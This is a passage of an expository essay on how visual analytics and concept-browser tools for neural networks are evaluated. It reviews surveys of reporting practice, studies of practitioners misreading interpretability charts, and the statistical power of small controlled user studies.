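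Researchers can build a tool around one to three examples and show that it works on them, but learn little about whether it would work on others. Subramonyam and Hullman compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. To show that a tool helps on average, researchers would have to study more cases and compare the results with what experts do without the tool.

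Papers also rarely said how hard it had been to find the examples. One exception explained that the researchers had explored many analyses with their tool before choosing which to publish. Lindsey and colleagues' report that about a quarter of their prompt graphs were satisfying is also useful, because without such a figure readers can't tell how many attempts came before a published example.

Some papers justified a new tool by citing the "great success" of earlier tools. Subramonyam and Hullman say this success was narrowly defined, because the papers about those tools often relied on the same kinds of evidence.

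Their own survey also has limits. After practising together on five papers, the two researchers divided the rest, so one person made most of the decisions about each paper. They could count only what the papers reported, so they may have missed improvements that engineers made to their networks after a study ended.

### Their recommendations

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that papers report seven things:

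- every dataset in the examples and the evaluation
- limits on the size of model or data that the tool can handle
- how long users need to learn the tool
- where users were confused or failed
- statistics for the model, and for the system around it, before and after any change
- the settings of each processing step, and how the researchers chose them
- how much time and effort it took to find the published examples

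Some papers in this history already do parts of this. Huang and colleagues described where their ten newcomers got stuck, and Zhao and colleagues gave the scores of their road-scene networks before and after they added shadows. The last item would probably be the most informative because it is the hardest for readers to work out themselves.

In the survey, Subramonyam and Hullman also ask researchers to explain how a general hope, such as combining human knowledge with a model, led to a particular design and test, and to say when they made a choice for convenience. In the longer term, they want closer work with machine-learning researchers and with the people who run models in practice. They call their suggestions tentative, since nobody has tested whether such reforms work in this field.

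Better reporting would help readers judge a paper, but a paper could follow all seven recommendations and still leave it unclear whether its tool was useful. Even a before-and-after comparison may show only that an expert improved a network while using the tool. To tell whether the tool helped, researchers would also need to find out what the expert could have done without it.

### A claim of unequivocal evidence

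Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, writing that their survey provides "unequivocal evidence showing the merits" of visual analytics in machine learning. If they are right, the doubts about small studies matter much less, because hundreds of papers together would provide evidence that a single paper can't.

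One survey collected papers from ten years of IEEE VIS, 2016 to 2025. It screened 255 candidates and removed those that didn't fit, such as papers without an interactive system. This left 184, although the abstract says more than 200. Each paper was coded in 24 categories covering the kind of model, the displays, the interactions and the actions people took. Two people independently coded 41 of the papers and agreed on about 94% of the codes.

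Evidence for a benefit has to come from the actions, which they sorted as follows. The counts in the first and third rows are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Action | Papers | Share of 184 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported, and the tool supported it | 111 | 60.3% |
| Reported, but outside the tool | 23 | 12.5% |
| Only envisioned | 22 | 12.0% |
| None | 28 | 15.2% |

This shows that someone took some action in 134 papers. None of the table's 24 categories records whether the action improved the model, so Dreyer and colleagues' failed repair of their skin-cancer network would count as much as their successful one.

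The categories also don't separate actions by outside users from actions by a paper's own authors. In Subramonyam and Hullman's sample, 12 of the 27 papers with a real action had actions only by their own authors.

Xing and colleagues support their conclusion with an argument from information theory. Developing a model is a search through an enormous number of possible models. A developer can see from a summary figure such as accuracy that something is wrong, but the figure leaves out most of the information about what to change. A chart keeps more of this information, and she can read it far more quickly than the raw data. Using charts and statistics together should therefore reduce the effort she needs to decide where to search next.

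That argument is plausible, but the counts don't test it. They show that people who use visual tools go on to change their models, but developers would do that even if the charts were useless, because changing models is their job. To test the argument, Xing and colleagues would need to compare them with developers who didn't have the tools, and their criteria for including papers exclude such developers. Published papers are also a favourable sample because researchers seldom write about a tool that helped nobody.

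The survey is better evidence about where people use these tools. Of the 118 papers only about developing models, 95 displayed information from the stage when developers evaluate a trained model. The most common actions were adjusting the training settings (39), changing the features the model uses (28), choosing samples (25) and editing data (20). Xing and colleagues say these 118 papers are 80% of the total, but they are 64%. The 80% figure seems to include another 29 papers that cover both development and later use.

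In the 28 papers without any action, people learned something about a model, but Xing and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how such understanding leads to improvements. Most findings made with browsers like Summit are of this kind.

Someone could still use their dataset to answer the question by adding two columns, one for who took the action and one for how much the model's performance changed. This wouldn't supply the missing comparison group, but it would separate successful actions from failed ones.

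### Misreading a clear chart

Small studies of specialists are more of a worry because even experienced people can misread a display. Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use two common tools to uncover the kinds of problem they face in their work. One was InterpretML's version of a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input, so that a person can read each input's effect from a chart. The other was SHAP, a software package that divides a prediction into contributions from the inputs.

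The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their daily work, watched eleven try to uncover such problems with the tools, and then surveyed 197 to measure on a larger scale what they had seen. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

The charts in these tools usually refer to inputs that already have names, such as age or income. Users of concept browsers must also work out what each channel or feature responds to, which is another chance to make a mistake. Misreading is probably at least as common with concept browsers, but the study didn't test this.

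Training may help people use these tools. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021), researchers gave ten machine-learning practitioners a new tool and interviewed them as they used it. Most could answer questions with it, but they struggled with background ideas such as prior class probabilities (how common each class is overall). The researchers concluded that even experienced users need a well-designed tutorial built into the tool. A tutorial might also have helped the participant who was puzzled by the cabs in ConceptExplainer.

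*Model Literacy* (2026) proposes that researchers evaluating a visual analytics tool treat users' knowledge of the underlying model as a separate factor. This would be useful in comparisons between groups, where the people who tried the new tool might score better because they already knew more about neural networks.

For *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), researchers showed students and university staff up to six explanations of how a network had classified a photograph of an animal, and asked them to choose up to two of the best. They concluded that simple satisfaction questionnaires are not enough to evaluate explanations, and recommended borrowing methods from survey research in psychology and trying the questions on a small group first.

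### The case for small studies

Sperrle and colleagues attribute small studies to the scarcity of experts and their limited time. Kahng and colleagues, for example, could find only a limited number of people at Facebook with a suitable model and an hour to spare. But Sperrle and colleagues say that researchers can and should evaluate systems for non-experts at scale. This applies to ConceptExplainer, which Huang and colleagues built for the many people who have never developed a network. When only experts can use the whole system, researchers can sometimes test a part of it on other people, as Park and colleagues did when 244 people judged their groups of channels.

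Small studies are also good at finding problems with a display. If a feature confuses one person in four, the chance that at least one of ten participants will stumble over it is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94

The ten newcomers probably revealed most of the common problems with ConceptExplainer, but ten people are too few to show how common each problem is. If two people in ten notice something, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 56%. Even if all six people in a study succeed at a task, the interval for the true success rate extends down to about 54%.

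Another defence is that a person exploring a network might find many different interesting things, so researchers can't score the results against a fixed answer. Sperrle and colleagues describe a way around this from three studies of topic models, which sort documents into themes. Experts refined the models, and then independent annotators rated the refined and original versions without knowing which was which.

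The same approach should work even better for concept browsers, because researchers can often check a claim against the network. If a participant exploring freely says that a network relies on snow to recognize shovels, researchers can remove the snow from the photographs and run the network again. They could therefore score her findings without deciding in advance what she should find.

The best argument for a case study is that one confirmed discovery can be valuable by itself. Anyone who uses ImageNet benefits from knowing that about a quarter of the tiger cat photographs may show tigers, no matter how many people overlooked them. Subramonyam and Hullman compare a successful usage scenario to an existence proof, because it shows that the tool can help at least once. They object to exploratory studies only when papers use them to draw general conclusions about how well a tool works.

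How much evidence a study needs therefore depends on what its authors want to claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| This network relies on shadows | Tests on the network, with no participants |
| Someone can find such a fault with this tool | One user who didn't know about the fault |
| Parts of this display confuse people | About ten users thinking aloud |
| People find more faults with this tool than without it | A controlled comparison |
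| Engineers build better networks with this tool | Results from many projects, with and without the tool |

A good case study can support the first two claims. The last two are usually the reason for building a tool, and case studies cannot establish them without a comparison.

### Comparisons that researchers have run

Sperrle and colleagues describe several controlled comparisons of visual analytics tools. In 2017, Ren and colleagues compared a tool for judging classifiers with an interactive confusion matrix. People were significantly faster with the new tool and preferred it. In 2020, Yan and colleagues compared a tool for finding unfairness in data with an existing industry tool, and participants made more correct discoveries with the new one. This measure is particularly useful because it covers both what people found and whether it was true.

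The system closest to a concept browser is a 2019 tool by Cai and colleagues, which lets users refine a search for similar medical images by adjusting concepts. Each participant used both this tool and a typical system for analysing cancer images, and the researchers balanced the order. To make the task realistically hard, they chose images on which pathologists had disagreed. According to Sperrle and colleagues, the reported results were answers to six rating questions and comments from the participants. The study had a baseline, but mostly measured opinions. It also tested a way of searching for images, not of understanding what a network has learned.

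Finding a fair baseline can be difficult. In 2019, Wang and colleagues built a visual tool for controlling automated machine learning. They said there were no similar systems and that comparing it with something drastically worse would be unfair, so they watched thirteen people use it instead. Designers of concept browsers have less reason to skip a comparison, since ConceptExplainer and ConceptViz, for example, both had obvious baselines.

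### What twelve people can detect

To test whether ConceptExplainer helps people understand an image classifier better than the confusion matrix and the photographs do, researchers could recruit twelve people, as the ConceptViz study did.

First, they would train two networks with known faults. In one, for example, one class might depend on a watermark and another on a black border like the one Achtibat and colleagues planted. Other classes would have no planted fault, so the researchers could also count false alarms.

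Each participant would use the browser on one network and the baseline on the other. Half would start with the browser and half with the baseline, in case people improve with practice. Within each half, the researchers would also swap the networks, in case one is harder to understand. This makes four arrangements with three people in each. Everyone would get the same amount of training and time with both tools.

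After each session, the participant would see 20 altered photographs, such as a van with its watermark removed, and predict which of two classes the network would choose. Someone who learned nothing would get about 10 right.

The researchers would then subtract each person's baseline score from her browser score and test whether the average difference is reliably above or below zero. The conventional test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no real difference. Researchers also usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist, which they call 80% power. The smallest difference that meets both conditions is approximately

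detectable difference ≈ (t₁ + t₂) × standard error

where t₁ comes from the 5% rule, t₂ from the 80% rule, and the standard error is the typical error in the measured average.

With twelve people who each use both tools, t₁ is 2.20 and t₂ is 0.88. The standard error is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how much they vary between people, divided by √12. The result is

(2.20 + 0.88) ÷ √12 ≈ 0.9 standard deviations

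If the researchers instead gave the browser to six people and the baseline to the other six, the result would be

(2.23 + 0.88) × √(1/6 + 1/6) ≈ 1.8 standard deviations

The two figures are in slightly different units because the first design uses the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores, while the second uses the standard deviation of the scores themselves. These standard deviations are equal if the correlation between a person's two scores is 0.5. If people who do well with one tool nearly always do well with the other, comparing the figures understates the first design's advantage.

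If both standard deviations are 3 questions, people who use both tools would need to get about 2.7 more questions right with the browser. With two separate groups, the gap would need to be about 5.4 questions. If the baseline group averaged 12 out of 20, the browser group would need to average more than 17, and few tools are likely to make that much difference in half an hour.

A benefit of half a standard deviation would still be worth having, but detecting it with 80% power takes about 34 people who each use both tools, or about 128 split between two groups. With twelve people using both, the chance of detecting it is roughly one in three. Finding no difference in a study of that size is therefore weak evidence that the tool doesn't help.

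A positive result from twelve people also needs some caution, because the average difference is significant only if it is at least 0.64 standard deviations. If the true benefit is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the browser's favour will exaggerate it. If researchers publish only successful studies, the literature will make the tools look better than they are.

Even with more participants, two networks would be a very small sample, and the browser might suit these two unusually well. Subramonyam and Hullman's warning about overfitting applies here too, so it would be better to train six or eight networks and give each participant a different pair. The planted faults might also be easier to find than real ones.

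To test whether the concepts cause the benefit, the researchers could add a version of the browser that replaces the concepts with random groups of image pieces. If people did equally well with this version, the benefit would come from the layout or the photographs, not the concepts.

The full study would take much less time than building a tool. Two-hour sessions with 34 people would total 68 hours, while Huang and colleagues spent about six months on sketches and prototypes. Finding 34 engineers might be hard, but ConceptExplainer's intended users need only some technical background, so students who haven't seen the tool would be suitable for a first test.
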